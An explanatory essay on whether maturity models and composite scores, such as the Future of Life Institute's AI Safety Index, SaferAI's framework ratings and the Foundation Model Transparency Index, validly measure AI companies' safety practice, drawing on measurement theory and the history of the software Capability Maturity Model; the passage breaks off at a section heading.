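# Do maturity models and composite scores for AI safety practice measure anything real?

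## What would it mean for a safety score to measure something real?

A maturity model places an organisation on an ordered scale according to which practices it has in place. A composite score is one number or grade computed from several indicators, each of which is a single item that someone judges. People use both to compare things they cannot observe directly, such as a software contractor's competence, a country's development and, in recent years, how responsibly a company builds AI systems.

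Maturity models date from 1973, when Richard Nolan fitted an S-shaped curve to the rising computing budgets of three firms and identified four stages of growth from it. In the mid-1980s Watts Humphrey, drawing on work at IBM, described five stages for software development, partly because the US Department of Defense wanted a way to judge its contractors. El Emam and Goldenson (1999) recount in *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments* how Humphrey's framework grew into the Software Engineering Institute's Capability Maturity Model (CMM). Composite scores developed separately in economics and social statistics. The best-known example is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income.

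Both maturity models and composite scores have carried over to AI. *AgentStripes* (2026), itself a maturity model for AI agents, lists more than six schemes for organisations that adopt or secure such agents. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades the leading developers in its AI Safety Index.

### One company, two verdicts

An assessor scores Larkfield, an invented AI developer, from 0 to 100 on each of five practices and counts a practice as in place if it scores 60 or above.

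| Practice | Level that requires it | Weight | Larkfield's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy on severe risks | 2 | 0.2 | 90 |
| Dangerous-capability tests before release | 2 | 0.3 | 80 |
| Recording and investigating incidents | 2 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Outside review of test results | 3 | 0.2 | 90 |
| Protection of models against theft | 3 | 0.1 | 70 |

In a staged model such as the CMM, an organisation reaches a level only when it meets the required practices of that level and every level below. Larkfield meets both level 3 practices but handles incidents badly, so it stays at level 1, the starting level. The weighted average of the same five scores is 71, which looks respectable.

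Now suppose Larkfield raises its incident score from 20 to 60. Its level rises from 1 to 3, but its average rises by only 8 points. If it instead raises its published policy score from 90 to 100, its average rises by 2 points and its level doesn't change. A competitor that scored 71 on every practice would match Larkfield's current average but be two levels higher.

An average and a staged model can give different results without any arithmetical mistake. An average is compensatory, meaning that strength in one indicator offsets weakness in another, while a staged model does not allow this. Before choosing between them, someone has to decide whether good outside review can make up for poor incident records, which is a question about safety.

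### Four things a score may track

Larkfield's figures also don't show what the assessor looked at. A score may track what a company publishes, what it does, how well that works, or how much harm results. It can be accurate about one of these without measuring the others.

Published documents are the easiest evidence to score. *Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (2025) graded five proprietary coding assistants on privacy from their policy documents and tied every score to a passage that others can look up. That is good evidence about the policies, but a vendor that ignored its own policy would get the same grade as one that followed it. The scale in *The Moral Check* (2026) has a category for this case. An organisation scoring 21 to 40 falls under "Cosmetic Compliance", which means it has published principles but has nothing to enforce them. An assessor needs evidence beyond the documents to place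 a company in that category.

An assessor with access to the company can establish what it does. Most maturity models aim to establish this and tend to go no further. *The CASE Framework* (2026) criticizes current maturity models for AI agents because they measure whether governance activities exist and how widely staff have adopted them, but not whether those are the right activities. Larkfield might test every AI model before release, as promised, but use tests that miss the dangerous capability.

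People ultimately care about harm, but it is hard to score because it depends on how many people use a product, what attackers try, and luck. A careless firm with few customers can go years without an incident, and the rarest and worst harms may not appear in any company's record.

El Emam and Goldenson pointed out that software assessments assume both that the model's practices are good and that the rating accurately reflects how far an organisation has implemented them. If ratings are unrelated to performance, either assumption could be wrong. Anyone trying to repair a scheme needs to know which, because inaccurate ratings call for better inspection, while poor practices need to be replaced. El Emam and Goldenson thought the distinction made little practical difference, because the practices and the rating procedure always come packaged together.

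### Reliability

Before asking what a score reflects, we should ask how reliable it is. Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent assessments of the same organisation give the same result. In classical test theory, an observed score is X = T + E, where T is the average over many hypothetical repeat assessments and E is random error. Reliability is then the share of the variation in X that comes from T.

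*Empirical Studies of Software Process Assessment Methods* (Goldenson, El Emam and colleagues, 1996) lists differences between occasions, assessors, instruments and questions within one instrument as sources of measurement error. A score is therefore one of a range of scores that the organisation might have received. If repeat assessments of Larkfield would vary by five points either way, a buyer can learn very little from a rival scoring 74 to Larkfield's 71.

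To check agreement between assessors, two teams rate the same organisation independently on the same evidence. Raw agreement overstates their consistency, because some of it would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Suppose two teams each judge 20 practices, each passes 16, and they agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%. Two teams passing practices at random at that rate would agree 68% of the time, so kappa is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38, which counts as only "fair" on the usual benchmark.

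High reliability does not make a score valid. El Emam and Goldenson give the example of measuring children's intelligence by how far they can throw a stone, which might be highly repeatable. Their other example, a fuel gauge that always reads five litres too high, is closer to what might go wrong with a safety score. The gauge's error is consistent, but it still shows five litres when the tank is empty.

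### Four kinds of validity

Validity is the extent to which a procedure measures what it is supposed to measure. Goldenson and colleagues divide it into four kinds, each with its own test. The right-hand column applies them to AI.

| Kind | Definition | Test | For an AI safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The items adequately sample the subject | Largely expert judgement | Do the indicators cover the practices that matter? |
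| Concurrent | Different assessment methods give equivalent scores | Correlation between the methods' scores | Do two indices rate the same companies alike? |
| Predictive | Scores help to predict later performance | Correlation with a measure of effectiveness | Do high scorers later have fewer failures? |
| Construct | Different methods measure the same concept | Multitrait-multimethod matrix; factor analysis | Is there one thing, "safety practice", behind the scores? |

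A multitrait-multimethod matrix shows the correlations between scores for several traits, each measured by several methods. Scores for the same trait from two methods should correlate more strongly than scores for two different traits from one method. If Larkfield's security and governance grades correlate mainly because the same analyst read the same website for both, the matrix should show that. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying variables that could account for the correlations among many indicators.

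The terminology has since changed. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats construct validity as the broad question of whether an instrument captures what it claims to, and the other kinds of validity as evidence for or against it. This wider sense is now common. The paper also groups concurrent and predictive validity together as correlation with an external criterion. These differences can make the labels misleading. For example, the privacy scorecard for coding assistants had its criteria reviewed by a legal expert and a data protection officer. The scorecard's paper describes this as protecting "construct validity", but in the older table it is a test of content validity.

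Content validity is the easiest kind of validity to obtain, and new AI schemes often have little else. According to *AgentStripes*, experts have reviewed one security maturity model for AI agents, and its designers have checked its coverage against known attack cases, but no organisation has yet applied it. The only support for another, the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model, comes from a simulation in which higher maturity went with fewer incidents, but that link depends on what the builders assumed about how practices affect incidents.

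Goldenson and colleagues thought predictive validity could be considered the most important kind of validity, which seems right for a score that influences contracts or regulation. Testing it requires years of outcome data.

The psychometrician Denny Borsboom sets a stricter standard, which *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies to an AI safety benchmark. Under this standard, a test is valid only if the construct exists and causes the responses, so correlations alone are not enough. Showing that the construct exists is already a problem for "safety". *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed about 210 benchmarks and found that only 79 explicitly grounded their definitions or proxies in an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. Those benchmarks test models, and a company score has to measure an even vaguer concept.

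### A trait behind the indicators, or a list that defines it

The evidence needed to support a score depends on how its indicators relate to the concept it is meant to measure. *Formative versus reflective measurement models* (Coltman, Devinney and colleagues, 2008) describes two ways they can relate.

In a reflective measure, an underlying trait causes the indicators. Each indicator is the trait times some loading, plus its own error. In an attitude scale, for example, a person's attitude shapes the answers to all the questions, so the answers should correlate, and dropping one question changes little. In a formative measure, the indicators together make up the concept. The standard example is the Human Development Index, which defines development as a combination of health, education and income, not as a hidden quantity that causes them. Formative indicators may correlate strongly, weakly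 or not at all, and removing one changes the concept being measured.

Reflective and formative scores therefore need different tests. A common statistic for reflective measures is Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of indicators and with the average correlation between them. Five indicators with an average correlation of 0.6 give an alpha of 0.88, close to the 0.9 that psychometricians recommend when important decisions depend on the result. At an average correlation of 0.1, alpha falls to 0.36, which would be a failure for a reflective score. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* (Kruasom, 2026) explains that alpha is not evidence for or against the validity of a formative score. The relevant evidence for a formative score is how well the indicators cover the subject, how relevant each one is, how much they overlap, and how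 the total relates to things outside it.

A safety score could be reflective, in which case a company's "safety culture" might show up in its testing, its security and its treatment of whistleblowers alike. A designer who believes this should expect those grades to move together, and should worry if they don't. Most company scores look more formative. MacCoun (2013), in *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses*, notes that psychiatrists argue for years over which criteria belong on a diagnostic checklist, which would be pointless if the criteria were interchangeable symptoms of one trait. People who design and criticise safety indices have the same sort of argument, which suggests that their criteria aren't interchangeable either. MacCoun calls the formative approach "measurement by fiat" and compares it to professional accreditation, where an authority decrees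 that a degree, some experience and an exam pass amount to being qualified. This is a legitimate approach, but the authority has to justify its list on grounds other than a high alpha.

Some methodologists reject formative measurement altogether. Jeffrey Edwards argues in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* that it rests on ideas about constructs and causality that are difficult to defend, and that reflective measures in a differently arranged model can serve the same purpose. For AI companies, this would probably mean measuring incident handling and security separately, each with several overlapping indicators, and being cautious about combining the two.

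The CMM's single scale implies one underlying trait, and it shows how that assumption can go unexamined. *The Internal Consistency of Key Process Areas in the Capability Maturity Model* (Jung and Goldenson, 2002) analysed 676 assessments and found three dimensions: one for the level 2 practices, one for level 3, and one for levels 4 and 5 together. Each was internally consistent, with an alpha above 0.9. Nolan's stages had done worse. A review quoted by El Emam and Goldenson concluded that the supposed signs of maturity did not reliably rise together, or even always move in the same direction.

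### Why a level is not a quantity

A staged model also claims that practices come in a particular order. MacCoun describes this structure, a Guttman scale, in which having a later item implies having all the earlier ones. This can be tested by recording the practices of many organisations and counting how often one has a level 3 practice without the level 2 ones, as Larkfield does. If such exceptions are common, the order is a rule that the model's designers imposed, like requiring a bachelor's degree before a doctorate, and does not describe how organisations develop. El Emam and Goldenson found no evidence either way on whether the order in software models matched the natural evolution of successful organisations, though organisations found the stages useful for setting priorities. Researchers can instead derive the order from data, as Dekleva and Drehmer did in *Measuring Software Engineering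 Evolution* (1997) with a Rasch model, which estimates how likely an organisation at any given point on the scale is to have each practice.

Even a scale that ranks things correctly may not have equal steps. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, called a scale that conveys only order "ordinal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from 1 to 10, though the gaps between the numbers have no meaning. McBride and Varkoi (2014), in *A method for aggregating ordinal process assessment measures*, write that process capability and maturity models "invariably use an ordinal scale".

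Averages of maturity levels can mislead because the numbers 1 to 5 are arbitrary apart from their order. Suppose one country has two AI companies, at levels 1 and 4, and another has two at level 2. The averages are 2.5 and 2, so the first country seems ahead. If the levels were relabelled 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the averages would become 3.5 and 4, putting the second country ahead even though no company had changed. The same problem arises when someone converts letter grades to points and averages them. Stevens conceded that this "illegal" arithmetic often leads to fruitful results, but insisted that the answers are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

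### The quarrel over totals

Writers on composite scores have long split into aggregators, who think a single summary is worth having, and non-aggregators, who regard the total as statistically meaningless. Non-aggregators argue that the components share no unit and that nothing in the data determines how much, say, a security audit should count relative to a whistleblower policy. Adding scores also loses information, as Maggino (2008) shows in *Choice of weights for subjective variables*. If one indicator runs from 1 to 4 and another from 1 to 3, three different pairs of scores add up to 5, and the total can't show which pair produced it. Using a statistical procedure to choose the weights doesn't help much, because it removes the choice from the analyst and gives the result what Maggino, following the economist Andrew Sharpe, calls a "false appearance of mathematical objectivity".

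Defenders of composite scores reply that decision-makers have to combine the grades anyway. A procurement officer with a dozen grades for each bidder still has to choose a bidder, and will weigh the grades privately if nobody does it in public. Others can at least dispute published weights. This argument seems right for a formative score that its designers present as a considered judgement about what matters, but it doesn't justify reading a total as a measured amount of safety.

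Buyers can also make decisions without a full total. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) introduces an index of how far AI providers let outsiders participate and hold them to account. It recommends that buyers set minimum thresholds, using the score calculated with the most cautious treatment of missing evidence.

Amartya Sen criticised reducing human development to one number, but came to support the Human Development Index after seeing how much attention and debate it attracted. That is a benefit, although a number can attract attention without measuring anything.

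## How are AI companies' safety practices scored?

The best-known scores for AI developers are all composites. They differ mostly in who judges the companies and what counts as evidence. One relies on a panel of experts who read a file on each company, while others rely on researchers using a checklist. Maturity models for AI also exist, but organisations mostly use them to assess themselves.

### Grades from a panel

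The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the fourth edition of a report published about twice a year, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute chose the companies mainly for the capability of their models and included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. The right-hand column below sorts the domains by the four things a score may track: publication, practice, effectiveness and harm.

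| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Mostly observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Dangerous-capability tests; outside testing before release | Practice, as companies report it |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks; watermarking; serious incidents | Effectiveness in tests, and some harm |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Risk identification; risk governance | Publication |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling very capable AI; safety research | Publication and some practice |
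| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure; whistleblowing | Publication and some practice |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published system prompts; signing of voluntary codes | Publication |

Indicators on a single topic can measure different things. For whistleblowing, one indicator covers how openly a company publishes its policy, another how good the policy is, and a third how the company has treated people who spoke up. Meta's policy did reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other cases.

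The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it was public: company policies, technical reports for new models, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. To fill gaps, the staff also sent each company a survey of 35 questions, many of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Completing the survey is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators, so a company that ignores it loses credit on that indicator, and it also does worse elsewhere because there is less evidence about its practices.

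Seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then read the files. Each reviewer assessed only the domains close to their expertise and gave every company a letter grade against an absolute standard. The institute set no weights within a domain, so one reviewer might care most about a company's legal structure and another about its treatment of whistleblowers. Reviewers did not have to state how they weighted these factors.

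The last two steps are plain averages. Suppose four reviewers give Larkfield, the invented company from the previous section, two Bs, a C and a D for governance. On the American scale these are worth 3, 3, 2 and 1, so the domain score is 2.25. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so each domain counts for a sixth of it, whether the domain contains four indicators or ten.

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
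|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
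| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Small scoring changes could alter several of the overall letter grades. OpenAI has a C in the institute's results table but a C+ in the accompanying text. The table's overall grades fit a rule that treats each letter's value as a minimum, so that a C+ needs 2.3 and a B- needs 2.7. If that is the rule, OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 and xAI missed a D- by 0.05, while Google DeepMind cleared its boundary by 0.01 and Meta by 0.02. If four reviewers had graded each domain, one of them raising one grade from C to B would have added 1/24, or about 0.04, to a company's total, enough to lift either Anthropic or OpenAI to the next grade. Large gaps, such as the one between Google DeepMind and Meta, are much less sensitive to such changes.

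The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate kappa or any other measure of how far the reviewers agreed. The published comments suggest some disagreement about how to treat missing evidence. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers.

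Some grades also depend on things that the domain's name doesn't suggest. According to the reviewers, the three leaders in Existential Safety have "no explicit safety strategy", and they outscored the rest because of their research and support for outside researchers. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published safety framework, but got a D- for Safety Frameworks instead of an F, partly because they had signed general commitments and had dedicated safety teams. The institute adds that these two companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. To help reviewers compare companies across countries, the institute gave them summaries of the relevant Chinese, European and American rules, but didn't tell them how to allow for the differences.

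The institute acknowledges most of the index's limits. It can't verify what companies report and must assume official statements are true. It often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that says little about them. It can't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this, and it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document. It also acknowledges that letting experts choose their own weights is in tension with treating companies consistently.

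The Current Harms domain comes closest to measuring outcomes, but much of its evidence consists of benchmark scores, which show how a model behaves in a test. In this edition, the institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use. Incidents affected the grades. Reviewers criticised xAI, which got an F, over reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including minors. The institute still thinks the domain understates harm, because effects such as psychosis or lost independence of thought are hard to count or attribute to one company.

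The institute concluded in the index that public messaging at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverges from what the companies do, and that stated commitments are therefore "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". If so, the index's scores deserve less trust in the domains that depend most on published commitments than in those that draw on outside testing or incident records.

### Scores from a checklist

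SaferAI, a research non-profit, rates only the commitments in companies' safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they identify, assess and limit severe risks from their AI models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists features that such policies share. These include a timetable for testing models, arrangements for internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy.

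At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, a group of companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. SaferAI scored the twelve companies that had done so, using only their frameworks. Its first ratings, from 2024, had also used research papers and technical reports on particular models. SaferAI dropped these because a paper may describe something a company did once and then abandoned, whereas a framework is a standing commitment. It also wanted to avoid favouring large companies that publish a lot.

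The assessors used 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used a checklist for each criterion and gave the framework one of seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 25% if it covers it partially with few details, 50% for moderate coverage with important gaps, and 100% only for meeting the highest possible standard. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). For some criteria, a company can reach the same objective by different routes, and the assessors count the better one. For example, a company that does little testing itself can still get full marks by commissioning robust tests from others.

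The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification** covers known risks, the search for unknown ones, and models of how a risk could turn into harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk the company will tolerate and which measurable thresholds trigger a response.
- **Risk treatment** covers security, safeguards against misuse and misalignment, and monitoring after release.
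- **Risk governance** covers who makes decisions, who checks them, and what the company tells outsiders.

The weights within each dimension are nested. In a SaferAI scoring sheet from the previous year, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), classifying known risks makes up 40% of risk identification, and covering the risks in the literature makes up half of that. Since risk identification is a quarter of the final score, covering the literature counts for 5% of it (0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5). The expertise of third parties who search for unknown hazards counts for only about 0.5%.

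Because these are weighted averages, they are compensatory. The companion sheet, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), has four equally weighted criteria for decision-making:

| Criterion (2025 scores) | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Named owners for every key risk | 25% | 75% |
| Risk committee at management level | 0% | 0% |
| Protocol for deciding whether to go ahead | 75% | 10% |
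| Procedure for escalating incidents | 75% | 75% |
| Average | 44% | 40% |

The two averages are close, although xAI had said almost nothing about how it would decide whether to go ahead. It made up most of the lost points by naming the people responsible for each risk.

The later study of twelve frameworks produced these scores:

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Overall |
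|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
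| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

SaferAI used its usual weights to calculate a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. The ceiling is 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve their frameworks a great deal by borrowing from one another. There is little to borrow for risk analysis and evaluation, where the ceiling is only 39%, compared with 75% for governance. No company committed to a process for discovering entirely new kinds of risk.

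SaferAI deliberately set a high standard, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that it does a third of what it reasonably could. The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI doesn't mean much either, because SaferAI accepts that reasonable assessors might disagree over whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. Under the 2025 weights, one such disagreement about the coverage of known risks would move a company's total by 1.25 points.

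SaferAI's scoring procedure gives some protection against careless errors. One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything for consistency, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This procedure doesn't test reliability, which would require two teams to score the frameworks independently. However, SaferAI publishes its reasons for every score, in over 100,000 words, so an outsider could repeat the exercise. It also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

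The more serious limit is that these ratings measure only what companies publish. SaferAI checks whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good. A company can score well for setting thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an audit by people who aren't qualified to do one. It can also break its commitments, as xAI did when it released its model Grok 4 without the usual technical report after committing to share test results. Conversely, a company with strong internal practices but a vague framework will score badly.

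The figures in the table are also out of date and reflect earlier frameworks. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, and Google DeepMind and Meta issued new frameworks in April 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute's index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its Safety Frameworks domain, although its panel assigns the grades, so the two schemes are not fully independent.

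### Scoring disclosure, and one person's scorecard

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much companies reveal about their foundation models, which are large AI models that developers adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 concern its distribution and use.

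The researchers first asked companies to write transparency reports. Most did, and the team compiled the information for the other six, using AI agents to search and checking the results by hand. The team then scored the companies and discussed the scores with them. The average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Five of the largest developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

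This index gives companies credit for disclosing information, regardless of what the information shows. For example, a company gets a point for revealing how much energy it used to train a model, even if it used a lot. Safety researchers would disagree about some of the indicators. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts in a company's favour because anyone can then inspect the model, but it also lets anyone remove the model's safeguards. The index is designed to measure what companies publish, which is much less of a problem for a measure of transparency than it would be for a score presented as a measure of safety.

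Even as a measure of transparency, the index partly reflects how much effort a company puts into taking part. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the index team scored considerably higher. The previous edition's average of 58 isn't directly comparable with the 2025 average because the researchers added indicators for new developments and made several others stricter, according to the index's official page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* takes these changes into account when it reports the fall. Still, some of the fall came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

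The index is still active. The team spent a year on the third edition, which came out in December 2025. They call the index annual, so a fourth edition is due about now.

AI Lab Watch is a much smaller operation, the work of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman. It scores companies on what they do to avert catastrophic risks, and readers can click the cells of its grid to see the evidence. Google DeepMind got 20% overall and Meta 5%. The scorecard is meant to measure practice, but Stein-Perlman relied on public information, so it covers only the practices that companies or others have made public.

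Announcing the current version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" and described the site as mostly a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then displayed so many numbers, one reply defended them as "much better than nothing". Both positions are reasonable, but a visitor who sees only a percentage won't know how little weight the scorecard's author gives it. The scorecard also seems to be dormant. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute dated the scorecard's last update to 15 September 2025. The institute still used the scorecard's list of technical safety research, after adding newer papers and more companies.

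### Maturity levels for AI

Staged schemes, by contrast, are mostly for organisations that want to know what to improve next, including the many that use AI without building advanced models.

One of them starts from the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary guide covering four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. The guide recommends activities but doesn't rank the organisations that carry them out. Ravit Dotan, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues added a ranking in *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024). An evaluator uses a questionnaire to score statements about the organisation's activities from 1 to 5. To score highly, the activities must cover the subject widely, be carried out robustly and draw on input from a diverse range of people. The evaluator can then combine the scores in several ways. Although it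 is called a maturity model, it is closer to a set of rating scales than to a staged model like the CMM, because a weakness in one area doesn't keep the whole organisation at a low level.

In 2025 OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software security flaws, published its AI Maturity Assessment, adapted from its older maturity model for secure software. The assessment covers eight areas, including governance, privacy, data management and operations, and each practice has three levels. At level 1, the organisation's activity is basic and often informal. At level 2, it consistently follows a defined process, and at level 3, it measures that process and keeps improving it.

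Both schemes are meant to measure what organisations do. How well they do so depends on whether the assessor checks records and interviews staff or just accepts the organisation's answers. Neither establishes whether the practices work. Dotan and colleagues presented their scheme as a foundation for evaluating organisations, not as a validated instrument. There seems to be no published study of whether independent assessors using either scheme would reach the same ratings, or whether organisations at higher levels have fewer failures. The experts who wrote the schemes may well have chosen sensible practices, but this is at most evidence of content validity, meaning that the schemes cover the relevant practices.

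### Levels that depend on the danger

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND, instead defines five security levels by the kind of attacker that a developer could probably stop from stealing a model. The table also shows the levels that Google DeepMind recommends for models with particular capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets.

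| RAND level | Attacker the developer could probably stop | Capability for which Google DeepMind recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks; harmful manipulation (all "2+") |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Accelerating AI research |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | Automating AI research |
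| 5 | The most capable state agencies in their top-priority operations | |

A RAND level is thus a claim about effectiveness, which most maturity models don't make. But a developer can't easily observe which attackers it would stop, so the RAND report also sets benchmarks, which are concrete security measures for each level. An assessor who checks for these measures is observing practice, not effectiveness, and has to trust the experts' judgement that the measures would be enough.

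Nobody seems to have tested that judgement across the scale. Professional testers could mount the kind of attack that level 2 or 3 should withstand, but they could not do the same for level 5, because no private firm has the means of a top intelligence service. A developer that has never detected an attack by such a service may be secure, may never have been attacked, or may have failed to notice.

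Companies can also adopt the scale without the benchmarks. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's mapping refers to RAND's "security goals and principles" but not its concrete measures. The institute's panel gave the company credit for the mapping, which is a published recommendation, though it could not find out which security level Google DeepMind had actually reached.

Like Google DeepMind's mapping, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) tie protection to what a model can do. People sometimes mistake ASLs for maturity levels because they are numbered in ascending order. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that Anthropic's original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require, and called those safeguards ASLs. Anthropic committed to pause if a model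 was about to reach the next capability level and the safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic modelled ASLs loosely on biosafety levels, and the comparison shows why an ASL is a poor measure of maturity. A laboratory that works with harmless yeast needs only the lowest biosafety level and would gain little by installing airlocks. That doesn't make it less mature than a laboratory that handles Ebola at the highest level. Suppose Larkfield and a competitor both operate at ASL-2, but only the competitor's model can help someone build a weapon. A maturity model would put the two companies on the same step, even though ASL-2 is enough for Larkfield and the competitor is being reckless by not meeting ASL-3.

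To turn ASLs into a score for safety practice, an assessor would have to compare the level a company has in place with the level its models require. This takes separate judgements of the safeguards and of what the models can do, and a company could score well by underestimating its models' capabilities. ASLs don't measure any of the four things, because they are a standard that Anthropic set for itself.

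AI Safety Levels (ASLs) have also become less central to Anthropic's policy. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in February and includes an appendix of notes on ASLs. Version 3.2, from April, still uses ASL-3 as a reference point. It commits the company to maintain or improve ASL-3 protections against the production of known types of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For novel types, it calls for protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses.

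## How were software maturity levels assigned, and did assessors agree?

Unlike the AI schemes, the older software maturity models have been tested for agreement between assessors, though less often than one might expect for ratings that affected military contracts.

In the early 1980s, the US Department of Defense paid heavily for misjudging which contractors could develop software (O'Connell, 2000, *Can you trust software capability evaluations?*). The department helped create the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, and Watts Humphrey moved there from IBM in 1986. *Characterizing the Software Process* (Humphrey, 1987) presented a maturity framework in June 1987. *A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors* (Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues, 1987), published that September at the Air Force's request, explained how to grade bidders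 with the framework.

In *A Mature View of the CMM*, Humphrey's colleague Bill Curtis maintains that the framework began as a guide to improvement and was later used to judge bidders. The difference matters because a firm can use a rough rating to decide what to fix next, but a bidder can unfairly lose a contract because of one.

The five levels date from 1987. In 1991 the SEI published the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), which grouped the practices for each level into key process areas. The table shows the 18 areas as Jung and Goldenson list them.

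| Level | What the organisation does | Key process areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Works without consistent procedures and relies on talented individuals | None |
| 2. Repeatable | Controls each project's costs, schedule and changes | Requirements management; project planning; project tracking and oversight; subcontract management; quality assurance; configuration management |
| 3. Defined | Uses a common, documented process across projects | Process focus; process definition; training; integrated software management; product engineering; intergroup coordination; peer reviews |
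| 4. Managed | Measures the process and sets numerical targets | Quantitative process management; software quality management |
| 5. Optimizing | Uses the measurements to prevent errors and improve the process | Defect prevention; technology change management; process change management |

### 85 questions and two pass marks

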